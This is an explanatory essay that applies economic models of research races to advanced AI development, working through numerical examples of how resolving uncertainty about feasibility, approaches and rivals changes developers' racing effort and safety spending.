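# Does resolving technical uncertainty about advanced AI make developers race harder?

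## What is being asked, and the order in which to answer it

Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass human experts at most intellectual work. None of them knows for certain whether its methods will work, how dangerous the result would be, or how close its rivals are. Economists call this kind of contest a research race, in which several developers spend on research and the first to succeed takes all or most of a prize. Economists developed the theory around patents in the late 1970s, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to AI, where the competitors also share a danger. One question of direct practical use is whether developers spend more on succeeding sooner when something they were unsure of becomes known, and what happens to their spending on safety.

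If a laboratory's experiments leave it nearly certain that one approach, such as scaling up large language models, will reach advanced AI, it must decide whether to publish. If it does, rivals who had been splitting their money among several approaches might put it all into this one. But safety researchers elsewhere would learn which kind of system they need to make safe, and a rival that saw how far behind it was might give up. A funder faces the same problem one step earlier, when it decides whether to pay for research on when advanced AI will arrive. A government faces it when it writes rules on what developers must disclose, and to whom.

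OpenAI made a milder version of this decision in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's internal record of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki granted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. From these figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast. They published the result in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thanked the company for sharing the figures "at a real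 cost to itself".

### The basic race

*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) sets up the simplest version. Each firm pays a sum at the start to buy a discovery rate, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not yet succeeded. A rate of 0.2 a year means roughly a one in sixty chance of success in the coming month, and the same chance the month after if no firm has succeeded by then. More money buys a higher rate, with diminishing returns past some point. The first firm to succeed takes the prize and the others get nothing.

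With two developers whose discovery rates are $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$P(\text{developer 1 wins}) = \frac{h_1}{h_1+h_2}.$$

In any brief moment, developer 1 finishes with a chance proportional to $h_1$ and developer 2 with a chance proportional to $h_2$, so whenever the race ends, the odds that developer 1 won are $h_1$ to $h_2$. The race lasts $1/(h_1+h_2)$ on average, as Hammond notes in a review of these models in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022). If the rates are 0.2 and 0.1 a year, developer 1 wins two times in three and the race lasts three years and four months on average. If developer 1 doubles its rate to 0.4, it wins four times in five and the average race lasts two years.

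That last step had two effects. The discovery came sooner, which may be good for everybody, leaving danger aside. Developer 2's chance also fell from a third to a fifth, by exactly as much as developer 1's rose, and developer 1 has no reason to care about this second effect except as a gain. Gilbert's survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between its profit if it invests and its profit if it does not, which leaves out the rival's loss. *Distributional Competition* (2026) contrasts the firm, which values the full prize, with a planner who cares about society as a whole and values only the time saved compared with when the rivals would have made the discovery anyway.

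The waste this causes is easiest to see in a special case. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that if discovery rates rise in proportion to spending and the firms are very patient, Loury's race becomes a lottery in which a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Suppose the prize is worth 100. Two developers then settle at spending 25 each, because at that point one more unit of money buys one more percentage point of winning, which is worth one unit. Together they spend half the value of the prize. If each had spent 1, their chances would still have been even, and since neither minds waiting, both would have been better off. But either one could then gain by raising its spending to 5, so they would not stay at 1.

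With a third developer, each spends about 22, so individual effort falls while the total rises from 50 to 67. Loury found more generally that when more firms join the race, each invests less but the discovery comes earlier. Lee and Wilde (1980), replying in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reversed the finding about individual investment by changing one assumption. Their firms pay as they go until somebody wins, instead of paying a lump sum. A faster rival then shortens the time a firm must keep paying for high effort, which makes that effort cheaper, so each firm spends more. AI developers pay in both ways. A data centre that a company has already built resembles Loury's lump sum, while salaries and rented computing power resemble Lee and Wilde's running cost. Whether one more rival makes each developer spend more or less therefore depends on how it pays its costs, which is a reason to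 distrust any general law about what makes developers race.

Neither model has a leader (the developer nearest to the goal) or a follower (one that is behind it), because past research does not affect a firm's present chances. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls this property memorylessness. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that such a contest is hardly a race, since nobody can pull ahead. Claims about leaders or followers therefore need a richer model.

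The patent models also leave out the possibility of disaster. An AI developer that speeds up takes some of the prize from its rivals and may expose them, and everyone else, to a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three laboratories, each of which counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a common rule on research shares would lengthen this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and tuned the strength of the competition to fit, so only the 69 is a result of the model. Still, leaders of real laboratories describe their position in much the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*,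 recall that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too and answered "I think so", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

### Five things a developer can learn

Everyone in Loury's model knows the discovery rates, the prize and the number of rivals. AI developers know none of these well, and a finding can speed up or slow down a race depending on which gap in their knowledge it fills.

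Feasibility is whether a developer's chosen route can reach the goal at all. In the formula above, this means whether the discovery rate is positive or zero, and a developer that is unsure must weight its effort by its belief that the rate is positive. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies a two-stage race in which the first stage has an unknown success rate. It builds on an earlier model by the economist Jay Pil Choi, in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent too, because the opponent learns that the task is easier than it feared.

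Which approach will work is a separate question from whether advanced AI is possible. Developers may all agree that it is possible and still disagree on whether scaled-up language models or some design that nobody has seriously tried will get there. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) models firms that choose which projects to fund from a range in which exactly one is correct. A firm that doesn't fund the correct project gets no innovation, however much it spends on the others. In this setting, a discovery changes which projects firms fund as well as how much they spend in total.

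A developer may also learn how much the result depends on effort rather than luck. A small lead in performance nearly guarantees a win when effort decides the result, but helps little when luck dominates. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, call the first kind of race more decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this by dividing the frontrunner's lead by a measure of technological uncertainty, so the same lead counts for less when uncertainty is large. A developer can be sure that the goal is within reach, and which approach will reach it, and still not know how much the result depends on effort.

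The disaster rate is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, and it need not move with the discovery rate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let it depend on how far the most capable system has run ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady pace. Developers can go as fast as they like at no risk until a system passes the threshold, after which even a developer that has stopped work stays exposed until safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Racing to Ruin*, instead assumes that the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development ends. What a developer should do on learning that the danger is high depends on which assumption is closer to the truth, and nobody has settled that.

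Finally, a developer may learn how far ahead or behind its rivals are. This is information about competitors rather than the technology, and it can make competition stronger or weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but compete harder and take more risk when they discover that they are close.

Real findings usually fall under more than one heading. Pachocki's figures are primarily information about where one rival stands, but they are also evidence about an approach. A sudden steepening in the returns to pretraining (the initial training of a model on very large bodies of text) suggests that pretraining can still yield more improvement than a competitor might have thought. The rival's position could make a competitor despair, while the evidence about pretraining could lead it to buy more computing power.

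### An answer can also be no

Resolving an uncertainty can bring good or bad news, and nobody knows in advance which it will be. People who worry that knowledge makes developers race harder tend to have the good news in mind, where a laboratory learns that its approach will work. Suppose a developer gives an approach a 40 per cent chance of working, and a decisive test exists. The test has a 40 per cent chance of raising that estimate to 100 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of lowering it to zero, so the average estimate after the test is still 40 per cent. A developer cannot expect a test to make it more hopeful on average, because if it did, it should already be more hopeful.

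So the effect on average effort depends on how effort changes with the developer's confidence. Suppose the test has a 40% chance of a yes, and the developer would spend 100 after a yes and nothing after a no, for an average of 40. If it spends 40 before the test, the test doesn't change its average effort. If the prize is so tempting that it already spends 80, the test halves its average effort. If it is waiting for proof and spends only 10, the test quadruples it. A yes raises effort in all three cases, even though the test's effect on average effort differs.

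Which effect matters also depends on who is deciding. A funder considering whether to commission a study can't choose which answer it will give, so the funder has to consider the average effect over both answers. A laboratory that already has the result needs to consider only the effect of that answer when deciding whether to publish.

Negative results also often fail to reach competitors. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) observes that a company may not see a competitor's breakdown or silent exit, and may carry on with a project that was bound to fail. Developers announce what worked far more readily than what did not. Anyone who concludes from the public record that new knowledge always speeds up a race has probably seen mostly positive results.

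### Three outcomes that can move apart

"Racing harder" usually means more racing effort, which is the total money, computing power or staff that developers devote to reaching the goal sooner. Safety spending, the resources and time that go into lowering the chance of disaster, is a separate outcome. It can be measured as an amount or as a share of a laboratory's resources. The amount can rise while the share falls, so a laboratory and its critics can truthfully report opposite trends. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and that 5 per cent of it goes to safety. Safety then gets 5 of 100 units at first and 20 of 400 a year later. If the share fell to 3 per cent over that year, safety would still get 12 units, more than twice the original amount.

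Whether the share or the amount of safety spending matters more depends on how the work needed for safety research grows with the size of AI systems. In Gan's model, the share determines how fast safety knowledge builds up. At a constant 5 per cent, the monthly pace stays the same however large the laboratory grows, as if bigger systems took proportionally more work to understand. If researchers could do most of their safety work on a fixed set of small models, the amount would be the better guide. There is no good measurement of how this work grows for AI as a whole, so a careful writer has to specify whether a claim about safety spending refers to the share or the amount.

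Neither measure of safety spending can substitute for a measure of racing effort. If a rule forced every laboratory in Gan's scenario to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, five times the starting share, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 54. Coordinated slowing would reduce it to about 4. Part of that gap comes from an assumption that favours delay, since half of the baseline safety learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power and comes with time. Still, a finding could increase safety spending on both measures and leave the world in more danger, because it increased speed by more.

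### The steps in order

1. Say which of the five things the finding settles, which answer it gives, and how likely that answer looked beforehand.
2. Work out what the answer does to total racing effort, including any money that moves from one approach to another.
3. Ask separately how the leader and the followers will respond, since the same news can spur one and discourage the other.
4. Work out what happens to safety spending, as an amount and as a share, and whether the disaster rate rises or falls as a result.
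5. Decide whether to seek the finding, publish it, share it with a few parties or keep it private, given who would act on it and how soon they would learn it anyway.
6. Compare the prediction with what developers did after similar findings, in earlier technologies and in AI, and trust it less wherever the model's assumptions fail to fit.

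## Learning whether the goal can be reached

The developers in Loury's race know from the start that their discovery rates are above zero, so they would learn nothing from ten fruitless years. If a developer's rate may be zero, each fruitless year is evidence against the route it is trying, and it has to decide how much to spend on something that may be impossible.

*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models a race in which, as time passes without a success, firms grow more pessimistic, cut their spending and may drop out.

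The belief falls according to Bayes' rule. Suppose two developers give the route a 40 per cent chance of working, and each would have a discovery rate of 0.2 a year if it works. In that case the chance that both still fail for three years is $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30 per cent. If the route doesn't work, they fail for certain. After three years of failure their belief is therefore

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.30}{0.4\times 0.30+0.6\times 1}\approx 0.17.$$

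With four such developers, the same three years would lower the belief to about 0.06, because four laboratories failing is stronger evidence than two. At any given belief, each firm tends to put in more effort when there are more competitors, but the belief also falls faster. This is why Malueg and Tsutsui could find no simple rule about the number of competitors.

### How effort follows belief

Malueg and Tsutsui had to simulate most of these spending paths numerically. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, changed the set-up enough to get an exact formula. Each developer chooses a research intensity $u$. The developer's discovery rate is $\lambda u$ if the goal is reachable and zero if it is impossible, where $\lambda$ measures how productive research is. An intensity of $u$ costs $u^2/2$ per unit of time, so doubling the discovery rate takes four times the spending. The winner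 gets a prize $W$ and the others get nothing.

Consider what a little more intensity brings. If the goal is impossible, it brings nothing. If the goal is reachable, it brings (in Hussain's set-up) the same gain as in a race where everybody is sure of success. So a developer with a belief $q$ in feasibility expects $q$ times the gain it would expect under certainty. With costs of $u^2/2$, the cost of a little more intensity is proportional to $u$ itself. The developer raises $u$ until cost and gain are equal, which gives

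$$u = q\,u_{\text{certain}}, \qquad \text{spending} = q^2 \times \text{spending}_{\text{certain}}.$$

Suppose a developer that is certain the route works has an intensity of 100 and spending of 100. A developer that gives the route a 40 per cent chance has an intensity of 40 and spending of 16. If it learns that the route works, its intensity rises 2.5-fold and its spending 6.25-fold. If it learns that the route can't work, both drop to zero. Since the chance of good news was 40 per cent, average intensity stays at 40, while average spending rises from 16 to 40. These figures assume that the developer did not expect to find out.

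The unchanged average intensity is a little misleading. Before the news, the developer puts in 40 whether or not the route works. After the news, it puts in 100, but only if the route works. So if the goal is reachable, the developer now moves towards it two and a half times as fast. For somebody worried about advanced AI arriving too soon, that speedup is the relevant figure rather than the average, because if the route doesn't work, advanced AI won't arrive that way at all.

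The more a developer doubted success was possible, the more its spending rises on learning that the goal can be reached. This news multiplies spending by 100 if the developer had put the probability at 0.1, but adds a little under a quarter if the developer had put it at 0.9. News about feasibility should therefore matter a great deal to sceptical outsiders and not much to laboratories that are already convinced.

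Some of those outsiders will join the race. Hussain calculates how many developers enter when each must first pay a fixed entry cost. With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 10, two developers enter at a belief of 0.4 and five enter when success is certain. Below a belief of 0.3 there is room for only one, so there is no race. Total spending at the start of the five-developer race under certainty is about 28 times that at the start of the two-developer race at 0.4. In a race of fixed size, each developer's spending rises only 6.25-fold. Hussain, who wants more innovation, suggests using conferences and publications to raise confidence and draw firms in, and cites Eli Lilly's conference on synthetic insulin as an example. If a technology may be dangerous, the same measures could do harm by drawing more developers into the race.

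### More rivals

Adding rivals to Hussain's race has two effects that pull against each other. At the start of the race, a developer that is certain of feasibility chooses an intensity of

$$u_{\text{certain}}=\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}\,\lambda W,$$

where $n$ is the number of developers. The fraction is 0.67 with two developers and 0.86 with four. With more rivals, staying in the race without having won is worth less, so winning now is worth more by comparison. But belief also falls faster when more laboratories are failing. On the first day nobody has failed yet, so only the spur to effort operates. The loss of hope builds up later and in the end outweighs it.

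The table applies Hussain's formulas to a case with a starting belief of 0.4 and an interest rate of zero. The prize is set so that a developer certain of success and facing one rival would have a discovery rate of 0.2 a year. The table shows each developer's discovery rate if the route works.

| Time without success | Belief, two developers | Rate of each | Belief, four developers | Rate of each |
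|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.103 |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.066 | 0.26 | 0.066 |
| 5 years | 0.26 | 0.052 | 0.16 | 0.040 |

After five years, each developer in the group of four is trying less hard than each in the group of two, but the four's combined search rate is still higher, at 0.16 a year compared with 0.10.

Another of Hussain's results deserves less trust. If the race goes on long enough, each developer's intensity settles at a steady level above zero, whatever its initial belief. Hussain uses this to explain why a few scientists persisted with cold fusion. But the result depends on an odd assumption that developers discount their future costs and not the future prize, which makes the cost of effort in the distant future seem tiny relative to the prize. If they discounted both, intensity would keep falling towards zero along with belief. With a fixed running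 cost, developers would stop sooner. Hussain notes that such a cost is why the firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model leave at a definite date.

### When the square rule fails

The square depends on Hussain's assumption about costs. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu instead assume that every unit of effort costs the same, up to a fixed maximum. A developer with such costs may do best to work at maximum effort or not at all. In *Contracts for Experimentation*, they show when a single worker should keep working, with the value of success set at 1. The worker should continue as long as the cost of the next period is no more than the believed probability that the goal is feasible, times the chance of success in that period if it is feasible.

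Suppose a feasible project has a 0.1 chance of success per period, and the worker believes with probability 0.4 that the project is feasible. If a period of work costs 0.03, the worker stops only when that belief falls to 0.3, so at 0.4 the worker is already at full effort. Learning that the project is feasible can't raise effort further, while learning that it is infeasible makes the worker stop, so resolving the question lowers average effort from 100 to 40 percent of the maximum. If a period costs 0.05, the worker stops at 0.5 and is idle at 0.4, so resolving the question raises average effort from zero to 40 percent. Which case fits an AI developer depends partly on its suppliers. A laboratory that already buys every chip it can get is close to its maximum effort, and good news about feasibility can't speed it up much until more chips arrive.

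Developers also have private evidence about feasibility, and they watch one another for hints. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007) studies a winner-take-all race in which each firm has its own information about the discovery rate. A firm that sees a rival leave can infer that the rival has lost hope, which creates a strong herding effect. Pessimistic firms leave too early, and if society is impatient enough for the invention, the race produces too little research instead of the usual excess. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) finds something similar in a two-stage race. Firms may give up too soon when the product is very valuable. When it is less valuable, they give up at the right level of pessimism, though they may do too much research before they reach it.

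Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, designed an experiment around the same concern, that doubt makes people abandon a contest whose goal is feasible. In laboratory contests where success might be impossible, Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with contests for experimentation*, found that keeping each contestant's results private worked better than making them public, whether the winner took the whole prize or successful contestants shared it. One plausible reason is that other people's failures are discouraging. Saying that people quit too early, or that one policy works better, assumes that everybody wants the invention soon. If the invention may cause a disaster, quitting early has some merit, and making failures public might slow the race.

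*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages states to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. However, the mathematics behind this claim concerns something other than feasibility. In a contest between two evenly matched states where the loser gets nothing, if one state is pausing, the other prefers to pause too once the harm it would suffer from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds a certain threshold. That threshold is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, and about 0.8 times that value when the parameter is 0.2.

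But in the formulas one of the two states always wins, so superintelligence is never impossible, and the parameter changes decisiveness instead. Adding doubt about feasibility to the model would not change either threshold. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody wins and nobody suffers the catastrophe, so doubt reduces the gains and losses from racing in the same proportion. Doubt would favor pausing only if trying to build superintelligence had a cost, which the model leaves out.

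### When developers expect an answer

In the cases so far, the news came as a surprise. A developer that knows an answer is coming can wait for it before investing. Whether waiting makes sense depends on whether the developer could recover the money once spent, and on what its rivals would do in the meantime.

Suppose a project costs 100, which the developer can never get back, and has a 50 per cent chance of yielding 250. Investing now is worth $0.5\times 250-100=25$ on average. Now suppose the developer will learn in a year whether the project works. If it waits, it invests only if the project works and gains 150, which at 10 per cent interest is worth about 136 today. The chance of this is 50 per cent, so waiting is worth about 68. Waiting is worth about 43 more than investing now because the developer avoids spending 100 on a project that fails, and this outweighs the interest lost by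 receiving the gain a year later.

In this example, expecting an answer reduces racing. The developer spends nothing this year and 50 on average next year, instead of 100 now. With a prize of 180, expecting an answer increases racing. Investing without the answer would lose 10 on average, so the developer would never invest if it expected no answer, but it spends 50 on average if it expects one.

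A rival spoils the waiting. Let $x$ be the chance that the rival takes the prize during the year, if the prize is there to be taken. In the example with 250, waiting is now worth $(1-x)\times 68$, and investing blind is better when

$$(1-x)\times 68 < 25, \quad\text{that is, when } x > 0.63 \text{ or so}.$$

This calculation favors investing now, because it assumes that a developer that moves at once is safe from the rival. If the rival might win anyway, the figure would have to be higher. But the direction is still clear enough. Developers that fear losing the prize invest before they know whether the goal can be reached, and by the time they find out, the 100 is spent and can't be recovered. A late answer can then affect only their running costs, such as salaries.

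### Whether rivals always destroy the value of waiting

Economists call a chance to invest later a real option. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models a patent race between two firms that each hold such an option. Each firm can start a research project at any time by paying an unrecoverable cost $K$, and from then on has a known discovery rate $h$. The value of the patent rises and falls at random. The firms are therefore uncertain about what the patent will be worth and when someone will win it, but they know the goal can be reached. Their reasons for waiting are still much the same as when that is in doubt.

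A firm with no rival should wait until the value of the patent reaches

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\times\frac{r+h}{h}\,K,$$

where $r$ is the interest rate and the patent's value has no upward trend. The second factor, multiplied by $K$, is the value at which the project just breaks even. The first is a mark-up for giving up the option to wait. The number $\beta$ is always above 1 and gets closer to it as the value of the patent becomes more volatile, so greater uncertainty means a bigger mark-up and a longer wait.

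If the interest rate is 5 per cent, volatility is 20 per cent a year, the discovery rate is 0.2 a year and the project costs 1, the project breaks even when the patent is worth 1.25. But a firm on its own waits until the patent is worth 2.33. When two firms compete, Weeds's equations imply that one starts at 1.31, barely above break-even, because each fears that the other will start first. The second firm waits until the patent is worth 2.98.

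Weeds also found an outcome in which both firms wait longer than a single firm would. Once one firm starts, it could win the patent at any moment, so the other has less to gain by waiting and follows sooner. A firm that foresees this may hold off to avoid setting off a race. Weeds compares the two to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one of them breaks for the finish. When the patent becomes valuable enough, both firms start research at once, after a long delay.

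This second outcome is more likely when the prize is more volatile, when interest rates are higher and when the discovery rate is lower. As the discovery rate becomes very high, the first firm starts at the break-even point. A race in which every developer thinks success could come soon therefore looks more like the rush than the lull, and most of them would already be racing when good news arrived. If success seems remote, the same news could lead them all to start at once.

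### Tan's race to deploy

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this line of theory to advanced AI. The decision in Tan's model comes late. Two developers are able to deploy a system, so its feasibility is no longer in question, and they must decide whether to release it before it is known to be safe. Let $s$ be the chance that it is safe, $V$ its value, $I$ the cost of deploying it and $D$ the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

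$$\text{deploy first: } sV-(1-s)D-I, \qquad \text{be second: } -(1-s)D.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever $V$ is above $I/s$, however large $D$ is.

With $I=10$, $s=0.8$ and $D=100$, each developer prefers to deploy first once the system is worth 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the damage from a catastrophe raises the upper value to 62.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow developers down if its only effect were to make them more afraid of a bigger one. Fear can make developers more willing to deploy when each trusts itself more than its rival. With these numbers, a developer that gives its own system an 80 per cent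 chance of being safe and its rival's a 70 per cent chance would deploy at any value above zero.

The cancellation is correct as algebra, but it depends on which options Tan compares. In this model, a developer can either deploy or be overtaken. The model leaves out the option of both developers holding back, in which case neither would face the expected loss of $(1-s)D$ and the size of $D$ would matter again. Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to stop, and find that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Tan accepts a version of this point. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could go back to weighing the catastrophe in the ordinary way.

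The model also does not measure how much competition reduces the value of waiting. Tan, like Weeds, describes $V$ as moving at random, but neither threshold depends on how volatile it is, and Tan leaves it to future research to price the option to wait. In the example of the project that costs 100, Tan's assumptions amount to making the rival certain to take the prize during the wait, so waiting is worth nothing.

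## Learning which approach works

Rivals have a reason to try different approaches to advanced AI until they learn which one works, and then they have a reason to try the same one. A small example separates the effect of this knowledge on which approach developers choose from its effect on how hard they work.

### Two laboratories and two approaches

Two laboratories compete for a prize of 100. Exactly one of two approaches works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Each laboratory picks an approach and a level of effort $e$, which is its chance of success if it has picked correctly. Effort costs $50e^2$. If both laboratories succeed, a coin toss decides which gets the prize.

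Suppose they pick different approaches. They can't both succeed, so a laboratory that succeeds always gets the prize. Its expected profit is

$$\tfrac12\times 100e-50e^2=50e-50e^2.$$

A little more effort raises expected winnings by 50 per unit and costs by $100e$ per unit, so the laboratory stops at $e=0.50$, where the two are equal. It spends 12.5 and expects a profit of 12.5. One laboratory is working on whichever approach is right, and it succeeds half the time, so the chance that somebody succeeds is 50 per cent.

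Neither laboratory wants to switch to the other's approach. If one did, it would have only an even chance of winning whenever both succeeded, and its best expected profit would fall to about 7.

Now both learn which approach works, and both work on it. If the rival's effort is $e'$, a laboratory that succeeds keeps the whole prize when the rival fails and half of it on average when the rival succeeds. Its expected profit is

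$$100e\left(1-\frac{e'}{2}\right)-50e^2,\quad\text{which is highest at}\quad e=1-\frac{e'}{2}.$$

The laboratories are in the same position, so $e=e'=2/3$, or about 0.67. Each now spends 22.2, 78 per cent more than before. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1/3)^2$, or 89 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the change of approach. If both had worked on the right approach and kept their effort at 0.50, the chance would have been 75 per cent.

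A laboratory without a rival would raise its effort more. Once it knew the right approach, its profit would be $100e-50e^2$, which is highest at $e=1$, so its effort would double from 0.50 and its spending would rise to 50. Competition for the same prize makes the increase smaller, because a success is worth less when the rival may succeed too. Two laboratories that pooled their profits and chose their effort levels together would not raise effort at all. They would both work on the right approach and stay at 0.50, since much of any extra effort would only duplicate a success they were going to have anyway.

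Large developers can afford to try both approaches at once. If each laboratory in the example could do so, paying for each approach separately, it would put an effort of 0.40 into each and spend 16 in total. Learning which approach works would still raise its spending to 22.2, but by 39 per cent instead of 78 per cent.

In Hussain's race, developers could learn that the technology was infeasible, and spending then fell to zero. Here, every possible finding identifies an approach that works, so spending rises either way. If it were also possible that neither approach worked, the finding would be partly about feasibility, and bad news could again reduce effort.

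### How much evidence it takes

Laboratories start to crowd together well before they are certain. Let $p$ be the chance that the favoured approach is the right one. If the laboratories are on separate approaches, the one on the favoured approach chooses $e=p$, and the other chooses $e=1-p$ and expects a profit of $50(1-p)^2$. By crossing over, the second laboratory could expect $50p^2(1-p/2)^2$. This is better when

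$$p\left(1-\frac p2\right)>1-p,\quad\text{that is, when } p>2-\sqrt2\approx 0.59.$$

Once they share an approach, each chooses $e=2p/(2+p)$.

| Chance that the favoured approach works | Where the laboratories work | Effort of each | Total spending | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Apart | 0.50 | 25 | 50% |
| 60% | Together | 0.46 | 21 | 43% |
| 80% | Together | 0.57 | 33 | 65% |
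| 100% | Together | 0.67 | 44 | 89% |

In this example, weak evidence that the first approach works slows the race. When the laboratories' confidence in it rises from 50 to 60 per cent, total spending and the chance of success both fall, because the laboratories have abandoned the second approach but are not yet confident enough in the first to spend heavily on it. Both figures return to their starting level when confidence reaches two thirds and keep rising after that, so strong evidence speeds up the race.

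### Projects that are too much alike

Economists have mostly studied a related question, whether competing firms choose projects that are more alike than is best for society. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model two firms choosing projects along a line. Firms with projects close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together, and the more unusual projects, towards the ends of the line, are more expensive. The winner takes everything, while society benefits only from the better of the two results. They find that the firms choose projects that are too similar. In a version of the model where the projects' results are independent, they also find that the firms spend too much.

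An example with round numbers shows the reason for the similarity. Suppose a standard approach has a 50 per cent chance of working, and all laboratories using it succeed or fail together. An unusual approach has an independent 30 per cent chance. If two laboratories succeed, each is equally likely to win a prize of 100, so two laboratories on the standard approach each expect 25. A laboratory that switched to the unusual approach would succeed alone 15 per cent of the time and tie with its rival another 15 per cent of the time, for an average of 22.5. It therefore stays with the standard approach, although switching would raise the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds from 50 to 65 per cent. Switching would benefit its rival, whose expected prize would rise from 25 to 42.5 because it would no longer tie every time it succeeded.

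This result holds only if unusual projects are worse in some way for the firm that tries them. Dasgupta and Maskin note that otherwise rivals and society would both want projects to be as different as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects for their own sake. In the model in Letina (2016), *The road not taken*, firms choose which projects to develop from a wide range. Stronger competition leads them to develop a greater variety, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Rivalry alone therefore does not explain why firms crowd into similar projects. They also need a shared view that one approach is cheaper or more likely to work, and a finding about approaches can give them that view.

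Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show how too many researchers end up on the problem they all favour. They assume a fixed number of researchers who choose freely among problems of different value. In their simplest case, one researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Suppose one problem is worth 300 and the other 180. If both researchers take the first, each expects half of 150, or 75. Both stay because either would expect only 67.5 from switching to the second. If they split up, the expected total value would be 180 instead of 150.

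Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, with many researchers and many problems, the best allocation of researchers would be worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive one, before counting the cost of moving people between problems. Researchers in their model work on separate problems, whereas AI developers are trying different approaches to the same goal. The model also fixes the number of researchers, so total effort can't change. It fits AI best over a year or two, while the supply of experienced researchers and advanced chips is roughly fixed. Over that time, news that favours one approach mainly shifts people and chips to it from the others.

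### Dead ends that firms keep to themselves

The two laboratories in the example learned the answer from an outside source. Real developers learn mostly by trying approaches, and many attempts fail. When exactly one of two approaches works, a failure on one is evidence for the other. Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, describe an earlier model of this kind by Chatterjee and Evans, in which two firms can see each other's choices and results. Each firm wants to try a different approach from its rival so that they don't make the discovery at the same time and compete away the profit. But by doing so, it risks leaving the right approach to the rival.

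However, a firm that finds a dead end has a reason to hide it, since the firm gains if its rivals keep working on that line of research. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that both start on a risky line. This line leads either to a valuable discovery, which everybody sees, or to a dead end, which only the firm that finds it sees. A second line is safe but worth less. A firm that finds a dead end moves to the safe line and says nothing, because an announcement would bring its rival there too.

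This silence causes two kinds of waste. First, the rival keeps working on something that cannot succeed. Second, a firm that sees no discovery from its rival begins to suspect that the rival found a dead end and left, so the less productive firm eventually gives up on the risky line of research even when it is good.

Akcigit and Liu quantify this by roughly fitting their model to the drug industry. The risky line has a 17 per cent chance of being good, and success on it is worth \$1.4 billion, against \$87 million on the safe line. The less productive firm gives up after 36 months without a result, when its confidence that the risky line is good has fallen to just under 6 per cent. Each successful risky drug takes the firms 14.9 years of combined work on the risky line, and would take 11 if they shared what they knew. By not sharing, they lose about 13 per cent of the value they could have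 created together. The loss would still be 12 per cent if the safe line were worth only a dollar more than it costs, because even that small gain gives a firm a reason to withhold what it knows.

In a race towards a dangerous technology, some of this waste is useful because it delays the point at which rivals crowd onto the same approach. When firms hide their dead ends, rivals stay spread over several approaches for longer than they would if everybody shared their failures. Akcigit and Liu also calculate payments that would make sharing worthwhile, with a firm that reports a dead end collecting money from its rival. When the safe line is worth \$10 million more than it costs, payments of \$4.7 million to the weaker firm and \$1.8 million to the stronger one would recover a loss of \$22 million. A scheme like this in AI would save money, but everybody would end up working on the same approach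 sooner.

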